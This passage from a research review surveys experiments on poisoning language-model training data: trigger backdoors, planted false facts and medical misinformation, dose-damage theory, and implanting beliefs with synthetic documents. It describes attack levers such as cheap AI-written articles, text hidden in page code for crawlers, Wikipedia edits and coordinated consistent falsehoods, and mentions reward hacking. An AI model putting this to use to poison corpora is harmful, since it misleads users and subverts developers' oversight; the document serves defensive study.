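To raise this to 10%, an attacker needs one false sentence for every nine true ones. If the corpus has 900 true sentences, the attacker has to plant 100 false ones. A corpus 20 times larger with the same mix of pages would have 18,000 true sentences and require 2,000 false ones. The attacker again needs a fixed share, but of the sentences about the French capital rather than of the whole corpus.

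So the experiment does not show that 250 web pages could change what a model says about a well-known fact. It is probably more relevant to obscure claims like bixonimania, but even that comparison is loose. A model has to learn to repeat a claim in answer to many different questions, while the backdoor needs only one fixed response to one fixed string.

A backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't use the trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. A planted false claim can reach every user who asks about the subject, which makes it more harmful but also easier to find for a tester who thinks to ask.

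### False comparisons that survive post-training

A year before the 250-document result, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted both backdoors and false claims in pretraining data and tested whether they persisted through post-training, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

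Two of the three backdoors survived post-training. One made the model produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and the other made it repeat the private text in its prompt. The third, meant to make the model obey harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety afterward, although its trigger often made the model incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller doses of the gibberish backdoor, and it clearly survived at 0.001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, a little over twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two results are fairly consistent, and suggest that post-training may not remove a simple backdoor even at a small dose. But Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model size, so their experiment could not show whether a larger corpus requires a larger dose.

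For false claims, the researchers used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest or a hippopotamus being heavier than an elephant. For each pair, they planted 40 questions with answers favouring the chosen side and held back 10 for the same kind of probability test that Graf and colleagues later used.

After post-training, models of every size were still biased towards the planted answers about both products and facts. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer that Texas is not larger than California, and supported it with wrong areas for both states (121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California).

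This shows that a false claim can outweigh true text, but the amount of planted text was very large. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, and there were only 4,000 different planted exchanges, most of them probably a few sentences long, so the models must have trained on each exchange hundreds of times.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could reach such a dose through Wikipedia alone. Earlier work estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before its regular snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so those edits would affect about 0.27% of the corpus. An attacker now seems able to do much less through Wikipedia, because it makes up so little of the newer Dolma 3 corpus that the same edits would reach only about 0.004% of the corpus's documents.

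### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested a much smaller dose of false claims in a *Nature Medicine* paper. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the paper for a US government patient-safety site. The researchers replaced part of the Pile, a widely used open training corpus, with false AI-written medical articles. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes their main finding that harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8% when vaccine misinformation made up one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate.

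The headline of Tangermann's article overstates the result by saying that "the whole thing" becomes compromised. The 4.8% is an increase over a clean model, and most of the output was presumably unaffected. The increase is still worrying because the amount of planted text was so small, and because there is plenty of accurate text about vaccines to counter it.

The price also weakens the idea that dilution protects large models. If the dose had to stay at 0.001%, poisoning a corpus of two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost $100 at the same rate. An attacker can afford to increase the dose as the corpus grows, but crawlers must still collect the articles and filters must let them through. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works, says an attacker could try hiding a fake article in a web page's code, so that crawlers save text that visitors never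 see. The team's example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical models. A medical benchmark covers many subjects, so a model can pick up false beliefs about vaccines and still answer nearly all the questions correctly. Souly and colleagues similarly found no significant drop in general benchmark scores when they tested a poisoned Pythia model. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

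The New York team's defense checks the model's answers rather than its training data. Software compares the medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags statements that the graph doesn't support. In a simulation, the defense caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, in close to real time and on consumer hardware.

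At that rate, 81 of every 1,000 harmful statements would still get through. The figure also leaves out false alarms, which could be common because true findings can't be confirmed if they're missing from the graph. But this kind of check doesn't depend on how a false claim got into the model, so it could work equally well on poisoning, honest errors and hallucinations. It should also catch bixonimania, as long as nobody has added the disease to the graph.

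### How general damage grows with the dose

Planted text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. They planted either gibberish or sudden switches into French, generally at higher doses than in research on backdoors. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training, using clean text for the test:

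Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

If ε is the planted share of tokens, the damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how much filtering reduces the damage. If a filter removes 90% of the planted text, the damage falls to a hundredth of its former level when a is 2, to a tenth when a is 1, and only to about a third when a is 0.5.

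Theories in which everything changes smoothly predict an exponent of 2. In these theories, the clean model is like a point at the bottom of a valley, where height is the loss on clean text. A little planted text shifts the model sideways by a distance proportional to the dose. Because the ground is level at the bottom, a small shift barely raises the loss, and the rise grows with the square of the distance, and therefore with the square of the dose.

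A model with a single weight w is enough to show this. Let the loss be w²/2 on clean text and (w − 1)²/2 on planted text. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) w²/2 + ε (w − 1)²/2

The lowest point is at w = ε, where the loss on clean text is ε²/2, so doubling the dose quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that the same square law generally holds for larger models if the losses are smooth and the clean model is at a proper minimum.

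Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of those conditions must fail. The explanation they propose depends on rare examples. In heavy-tailed data, a small number of extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Imagine a training method that caps the influence of any one example at a level τ. A higher cap lets the model learn more from rare clean examples, and the error from ignoring them shrinks as τ^(−β). But it also gives planted examples more pull, which grows as ε × τ^γ. The best cap balances the two errors, and it is higher when there is less planted text. Because the cap moves with the dose, the square law breaks down, and the exponent becomes

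a = 2β / (β + γ)

When β and γ both equal 1, damage is proportional to the dose. The exponent returns to 2 only as β becomes very large, meaning that extreme examples are too rare to matter.

Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model exactly and found that the exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one version, the exponent is 1 when data is plentiful and 0.5 when data is scarce. With little data, a single planted example can dominate a feature that appears in few clean examples. This resembles the rare trigger, which no clean text counteracts.

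The link to real language models is less certain. Ordinary pretraining has no such cap, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time has the same effect, because a model learns some patterns so slowly that training ends first. They call this a modelling hypothesis, and their measurements of the required heavy tail come from one model with 168 million parameters. The exponent a also changed with model size and during training, so no single value applies to every model.

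Still, a power law would help explain why a backdoor can escape notice. If a is 1, cutting the dose from 1% to the 0.00016% that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model makes the general damage more than 6,000 times smaller. Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not extend to very small doses. If it does, a developer would be unlikely to find a 250-document backdoor by checking how well the model predicts clean text.

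### The experiments compared

Percentages in the dose column are shares of training tokens unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | Goal | Dose | Model size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 600M–13B | 100 failed; 250 and 500 worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, resumed pretraining | Switch to German after a trigger | 0.1–5% of samples | 6.9B | Success depended mainly on the number of planted samples |
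| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Obey harmful requests after a trigger | About 30 examples for 80% success, by the fitted formula | 8B | A hundredfold increase in data barely changed the number |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.0001–0.1% | 604M–7B | Clearly survived post-training from 0.001% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Obey harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | 604M–7B | No measurable effect on safety after post-training |
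| Zhang and colleagues | False facts and product preferences | 0.1% | 604M–7B | Bias towards the planted side survived post-training |
| Alber and colleagues, as quoted by Tangermann | Vaccine misinformation | 0.001% (2,000 articles) | Corpus of 100B tokens | Harmful content up 4.8%; benchmark scores unchanged |
| Halder and colleagues | General damage from gibberish or French | A range of shares, mostly higher than in backdoor studies | 135M–1.29B | Damage followed a power law with a fractional exponent |

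## When a corpus contradicts itself, does a model favour the truth?

Next-word prediction rewards a model for matching its corpus, so if the corpus names Paris and Berlin equally often as the capital of France, the model should be equally likely to give either answer. Yet models trained on a web full of contradictions often answer correctly, even on subjects where false claims are common.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a model might favour the truth, and each implies a different way to mislead it. People may repeat true claims more often than false ones, in which case an attacker needs to publish a large volume of false text. True claims may appear in recognisable kinds of writing, in which case the attacker needs to imitate a style such as that of a newspaper. Or errors may differ from one another while the truth stays the same, and the attacker then needs many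 pages that make the same false claim.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The paper distinguishes two kinds of mistake. When asked for 1,241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 (the product is 152,643), because it had not learned multiplication well enough. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The paper calls this second kind an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because the answer is likely in its training text. A model that learns better from its training text should make fewer mistakes of the first kind but could produce more imitative falsehoods.

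The best model tested in TruthfulQA was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. The largest models were generally the least truthful. That may be partly because TruthfulQA selected 437 of its questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

The tendency of larger models to repeat more popular errors has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, reports that scores now seem to improve with size even before post-training, and that post-training raises them much further. The scores need some caution, however, because two studies could often pick out the true answers without seeing the questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations.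 TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reached 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version with a simple decision tree. Some of the reference answers are also wrong or outdated, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

A bigger problem here is that nobody knows how often each misconception, or its debunking, appears in a model's corpus, so TruthfulQA can't show why a model gets an answer right. Finding out why requires experiments in which researchers control the training text.

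### Repetition

The simplest explanation is that a model favours the claim it saw most often. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that a model trained on conflicting claims may pick among them at random or give the most frequent one.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model with about a billion parameters could recall at intervals during pretraining. The model recalled frequent facts better, but frequency didn't fully determine what it learned or forgot. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in over 1,000 passages between checks, and learned 8% of those that appeared in only one to ten.

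### Style and apparent authorship

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) suggests that a model learns to recognise types of author, because whether a writer resembles the BBC or a conspiracy site helps predict what they will write. If truthful authors have enough in common, the model can group them into a "truthful persona" and predict that each will be right, even on a subject where its training data includes only the others' writing.

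Joshi and colleagues' main evidence comes from fine-tuning Alpaca, an early open assistant, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Truthful answers to the other, unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the figure to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the leakage that Namjoo and colleagues found comes mostly from negation. Alpaca may therefore have partly learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

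A second experiment used arithmetic equations written by invented authors, with a true and a false meaning for each operator. When some authors were right about nearly every operator, a small model treated another author, who was reliable on three operators, as reliable on a fourth that it had seen only other authors use. When each of the other authors was right about a different set of operators, the model did not generalise in this way, and it gave wrong answers on the fourth operator even for the most truthful author.

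Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how this could work without cues from style. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500, they began to represent internally whether the first statement was true, and became less confident of the memorised answer after a false one. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved similarly. It gave a correct answer about 4.6 times lower probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. In the small models, though, the false answers were random and "true" only meant the answer that was frequent in training, so a falsehood that many pages repeat would count as true.

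The effect of style seems to depend on agreement in the same way. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model favoured the details from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons, and over those from social media posts in 60.7%. It also favoured biographies with good spelling over those with bad spelling. The researchers then added neutral-style biographies that supported one version or the other. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when both versions had equal support, and reversed when the novel-style version had nine times as much.

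So a model can learn that newspapers usually agree with the rest of the corpus, and give their claims extra weight. This is reasonable, but an attacker can imitate the style of a trusted source. Machine-written text is usually fluent and well spelled, and the bixonimania preprints had the form of scientific papers.

### Scattered errors

Suppose a source gives the correct answer 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from ten answers, one of which is correct. Overall, it will give the correct answer 46% of the time and each wrong one 6% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies exactly and always outputs its most likely answer will be right every time, although its source is usually wrong. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version of this result for low-temperature sampling, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most likely output. The errors have to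 be uncorrelated, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes. If the source gave the same wrong answer whenever it was wrong, that answer would have 54% of the probability and the model would always be wrong.

This protects users, but it doesn't mean that training favours the truth. The model in the example still assigns 54% of its probability to false answers, the same as their share of the answers in its corpus.

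A stronger idea is that training gives true answers more probability than their share of the corpus. Prediction is closely related to compression, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. For example, one set of arithmetic rules predicts every correct solution, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If training favours compact explanations, correct answers should gain probability at the expense of random errors. They should have no such advantage over a consistent false rule, which is just as compact as the true one.

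### A corpus that is half wrong

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models favour the truth when a corpus contradicts itself by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice in the main corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions applied a single false rule to every problem of a type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

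The usual way to test such a model is to compare its probability for the correct answer with its probability for one wrong answer. That is misleading when there are many possible errors. Take a model that gives the truth a probability of 0.5 and each of ten errors 0.05. The truth wins every comparison by ten to one, yet the model gives just as much probability to false answers as to the true one. The two-answer measure described in the opening section, b / (a + b), has the same weakness. Krestnikov instead adds up every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

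share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false answers))

In the example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, whereas counting only one of the errors would give 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.91. When all the errors are counted, a model that just matches the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%, however many forms the errors take.

The table shows the results for the main corpus. "Pairs won" is the share of problems on which the model favours the correct solution over the one error in the corpus.

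| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share, one error counted | Random errors: share, all errors counted | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12M | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26M | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86M | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points above the neutral 50%. The pairwise test would have suggested a much larger effect, and one at every model size. The full measure shows no preference for the truth in models with fewer than 86 million parameters.

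Small models spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low figures don't show that they favour errors. On a related corpus with no errors, where the share should be 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%. This effect could hide a small preference for the truth. On a second corpus, where each problem has either a right or a wrong solution, models with 12 million parameters or more showed the preference, which reached 59.4% at 86 million.

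Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rule. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

### When the model can learn which error to expect

Krestnikov then trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each, changing only the rule for choosing which wrong answer to include in the corpus. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was about five points above the neutral 50% (54.9% in the model with 474 million parameters). When the choice depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a rule the model could learn, the share fell to about seven points below neutral (43.4%). Rules that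 depended on two or three digits were harder to learn and left the share close to 50%.

The swing suggests that predictability lets an error compete with the truth. But the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer the corpus would have used, so the 43.4% doesn't show that the model came to favour the falsehood. The model may have become less certain of the arithmetic and spread its probability over more answers. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

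An earlier version of the paper argued that compression was the cause, a claim Krestnikov has since withdrawn. When one of its experiments raised the number of false rules from one to two, the correct answer went from winning 47% of pairs to 79%. The full share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the errors between two rules. A later test lengthened a single false rule by having it store between 1 and 64 constants. If compression were the cause, longer rules should have lost more probability to the truth. At 86 million parameters, the full share instead fell from 55.6% with one constant to 51.3% with 64. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but these experiments do not measure it.

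That test also produced an exception. The shortest rule added the same number to the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. Although this error was consistent, the truth kept a share above 50% at every model size. Some consistent errors evidently lose out to the truth, but it is not clear what sets them apart, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

### The advantage of coordinated falsehood

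Suppose 100 pages state how many people police charged with deliberately starting the Australian bushfires. Thirty give the correct figure, 24, and 70 give a wrong one. If the wrong pages give 35 different numbers, two pages for each, a model whose probabilities match these frequencies will still have 24 as its most likely answer, at 30%. If all 70 wrong pages say 183, the amount of false text is the same, but the most likely answer becomes 183, at 70%.

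Krestnikov's smallest models behaved much like this. They favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors misled the models less. With four different errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the corpus.

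An attacker should therefore gain more from repeating one story than from publishing many incompatible ones. The same reasoning applies to unintended errors in generated text. Hallucinations that vary from page to page would partly cancel out, but a mistake that one popular chatbot makes every time could reach thousands of pages. Removing duplicate pages would not help much if each page worded the mistake differently.

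These experiments support that conclusion only in part. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger, go through post-training, and learn from text with clues about who wrote it. Arithmetic is also unusual because a model can work out the right answer from rules, which it can't do for whether an eye condition exists. A test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs came closer to real text. It replaced names consistently in half of the training text, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo", and models with up to 86 million parameters again did not favour the original names. The full measure didn't work for random replacements in this test because there were too many possible wrong names.

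Real falsehoods also have to fit with other facts. If Berlin were the capital of France, the French parliament and most foreign embassies would be in the wrong city. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rule's results against other calculations, the model favoured the correct solution in 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there is no full share for that experiment. Larger models have learned many more facts that a false claim could contradict, and researchers have tested how well this protects them by implanting false beliefs directly.

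## How deeply does a learned falsehood take hold?

A model trained on the claim that Berlin is the capital of France might only complete that one sentence wrongly, or it might also send a traveller to Berlin to visit the French parliament. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this difference belief depth and measure it with three tests:

- Generality: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks that don't mention it.
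- Robustness: whether the model keeps to the claim when someone disputes it or tells the model to check its own reasoning.
- Internal representation: whether the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, are similar for the claim and for true statements.

One of their false claims is that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test how broadly the model applied this claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

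### Twenty-four false claims

The team implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open assistant from Meta. For each claim, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, because the claim alone leaves questions unanswered. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, a reader would want to know whether the year was still the same length.

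They compared three ways of implanting a claim. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. For document training, they had a model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per claim.

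Weight editing did worst, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others. Models taught by prompting or document training applied the claims well in related tasks, except for the most absurd ones, but the two methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the claims. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had rejected it. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model gave the true result, while the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

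Document-trained models also maintained most claims through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, and often argued back using details from their training documents. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar weakness in prompting. When a false claim appeared only in the prompt, Qwen3-8B treated it as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. When it went along with the claim, it usually named the prompt as the source. Training the model on 10,000 other false claims raised the figure to 86% for new claims, but it still gave these up more easily under push-back than claims it had learned from documents.

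For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. A standard probe classified most implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from a prompt or from documents. In a harder test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller Llama model and searched its activations for any single pattern that separated the false claims from the true ones across all subjects. The table shows the results of document training for each class of claim.

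| Class of claim | Example | Under challenge | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia dropped its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
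| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

The probe's ability to detect a learned falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe relied partly on quirks of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

Models held absurd claims inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Bixonimania is more like the events in the top row, because nothing in a model's earlier training data contradicted it. Such claims seem to be the easiest to implant. The probability that the untrained model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well how well training would implant the claim (r² of about 0.6 on most tests).

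A model might also only be pretending to believe a falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs may be pretence, and that they can vary with context. Slocum and colleagues tested for pretence by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, this model dropped subtle claims and false past events much more often than the document-trained model did, so the document-trained model was probably not pretending to believe those two kinds of claim.

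Document training has had less success with values. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop a habit of reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour, but it failed, even with ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used per claim.

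### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. False claims typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and absurd claims needed more. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, although the comparison is rough because the models in the backdoor experiment were trained from scratch. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones.

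Consistency among the documents mattered more than realism. The team's first documents contradicted one another, were vague about the claim and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Revising them to agree with one another and state the claim plainly strengthened the belief considerably, while making them more realistic did little. This fits Krestnikov's finding that a consistent falsehood competes with the truth better than scattered errors do.

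With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single text were enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the claim in related tasks much more when the documents came from many different prompts. A spammer who copies one paragraph across thousands of pages might therefore change a model's answers, while a campaign that spreads the same story through news reports, manuals and forum posts could also change how the model handles related tasks.

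The apparent credibility of the source had almost no effect on how strongly the model believed the claim. The belief was equally strong whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened it somewhat on some tests. Li and colleagues had found that models prefer newspaper-style text when given conflicting accounts, but here every document about the claim agreed. A later section covers whether models can learn to weight sources.

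Warnings didn't help much either. The team put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. The researchers did prevent the belief from forming when they trained a model on conversations in which its instructions called the claim false and told it to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer repeated the claim.

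### When the corpus contains both versions

All of those documents supported the same claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the mix of true and false claims. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, using text about 52 items, each with a true answer and a plausible false one (for the fastest animal, the cheetah and the tiger). The text included encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts and other styles.

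| False share of the added text | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout, so the models mainly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than just becoming less sure.

Models often held the true answer for a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly to the false one. In the runs with only false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. A developer who tests a model only occasionally could easily do so just before a switch. Answers shifted more on familiar, concrete facts than on specialised ones, whereas one would expect the reverse if repetition in the original corpus protects a fact.

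Churina and colleagues found most of the damage in the last layers of the network. Copying activations from an unpoisoned model into a single late layer restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. A poisoned model can also retain a trace of the truth. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on false facts and used a probe to measure how far the true version still outranked the false one. The larger this margin, the more the model misbehaved on other questions (a correlation of 0.96 on one set and 0.77 on another), so a shallow false belief isn't necessarily harmless.

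Narrow training may also have damaged Churina and colleagues' models more generally. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply in every poisoned condition. When asked to justify a false answer, early versions of the models gave coherent reasons, such as that helium has four protons, but later ones produced repetitive or fragmented text. Some of the wrong answers could therefore come from this general damage. In Russian, the models gave more answers that matched neither the true answer nor the false one, whereas Slocum and colleagues' implanted claims carried over fully into Russian and three other languages. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and more varied documents, which may explain the difference.

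### False answers and false decisions

Tian and Rizoiu built a game, Guess the Capital, to test whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They trained models on repeated false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each target country. Control models got the same number of extra true statements. For the two smallest models, the shared text also included 465 true statements for each target country.

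The board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model isn't shown the board. It answers seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities, and a program picks the card that best fits the answers. The program's rule is fixed, so its pick changes only if the answers change. The correct answers for any two cards differ on exactly four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the result. The false capital can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers match it, or two if a tie-break favours it.

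| Model | Direct questions: false capital preferred | Game: false capital picked (control → poisoned) | Game: true capital picked (control → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
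| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the direct answers would greatly overestimate how often these models act on the falsehood.

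The auditor would also miss wrong decisions that come from a planted claim but don't resemble it. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, and false capitals account for only 10.3 of them. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city, such as Madrid.

One likely reason for the gap is that the false statements used only five sentence patterns. The models may have learned to complete those sentences without learning to use the fact, much as paraphrases changed only direct answers in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. In a smaller test that supports this, Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the model had to name the capital first, 63 of 231 answers gave the false city's currency or continent, compared with one when it gave only the final answer. A model that writes out its reasoning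 might therefore pass on more of what it has falsely learned, although this model was small and few of the questions met the researchers' strictest checks.

### Correct answers that hide a change

A model can also pass a direct test on a fact and still choose the falsehood in another task. With 500 false statements per country against 465 true ones, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would pass a direct test. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct pick changed to the false capital in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 boards, respectively.

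The probabilities help explain this. For the facts that passed, the smaller model originally gave the true capital a log probability per token 18.4 higher than the false one, a ratio of about 100 million to one. After poisoning, the margin was 0.15, or about 1.16 to one. That puts the falsehood at 0.46 on the preference measure from the opening section, b / (a + b), so a test that checks only which answer is more probable would show no change.

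Comparing a model's scores for two fixed answers can also fail to show what the model will write. In three model families, some replies stated the false capital even though the true one scored higher. The researchers found no case of the reverse.

### What correction restores

Further training on clean text did not remove the falsehoods. After 2,048 training updates on text that left out the target countries, the number of replies beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments faded under clean training, but a developer can't assume that false facts will too.

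Training on the true statements restored the correct answers, but not in every test. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu first replaced every true statement about the target countries with a false one, then corrected the models with the same number of updates. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons, but picked it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models given the same training on true statements, but never poisoned, picked it on 88.4%.

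Before the correction, the poisoned models had played well, with 81.1% to 93.5% of their picks correct. Afterwards, they rarely picked the false capitals (25 of 825 boards), but they apparently could no longer answer this kind of question about these countries. They replied "true" about half the time, whether or not it was the right answer.

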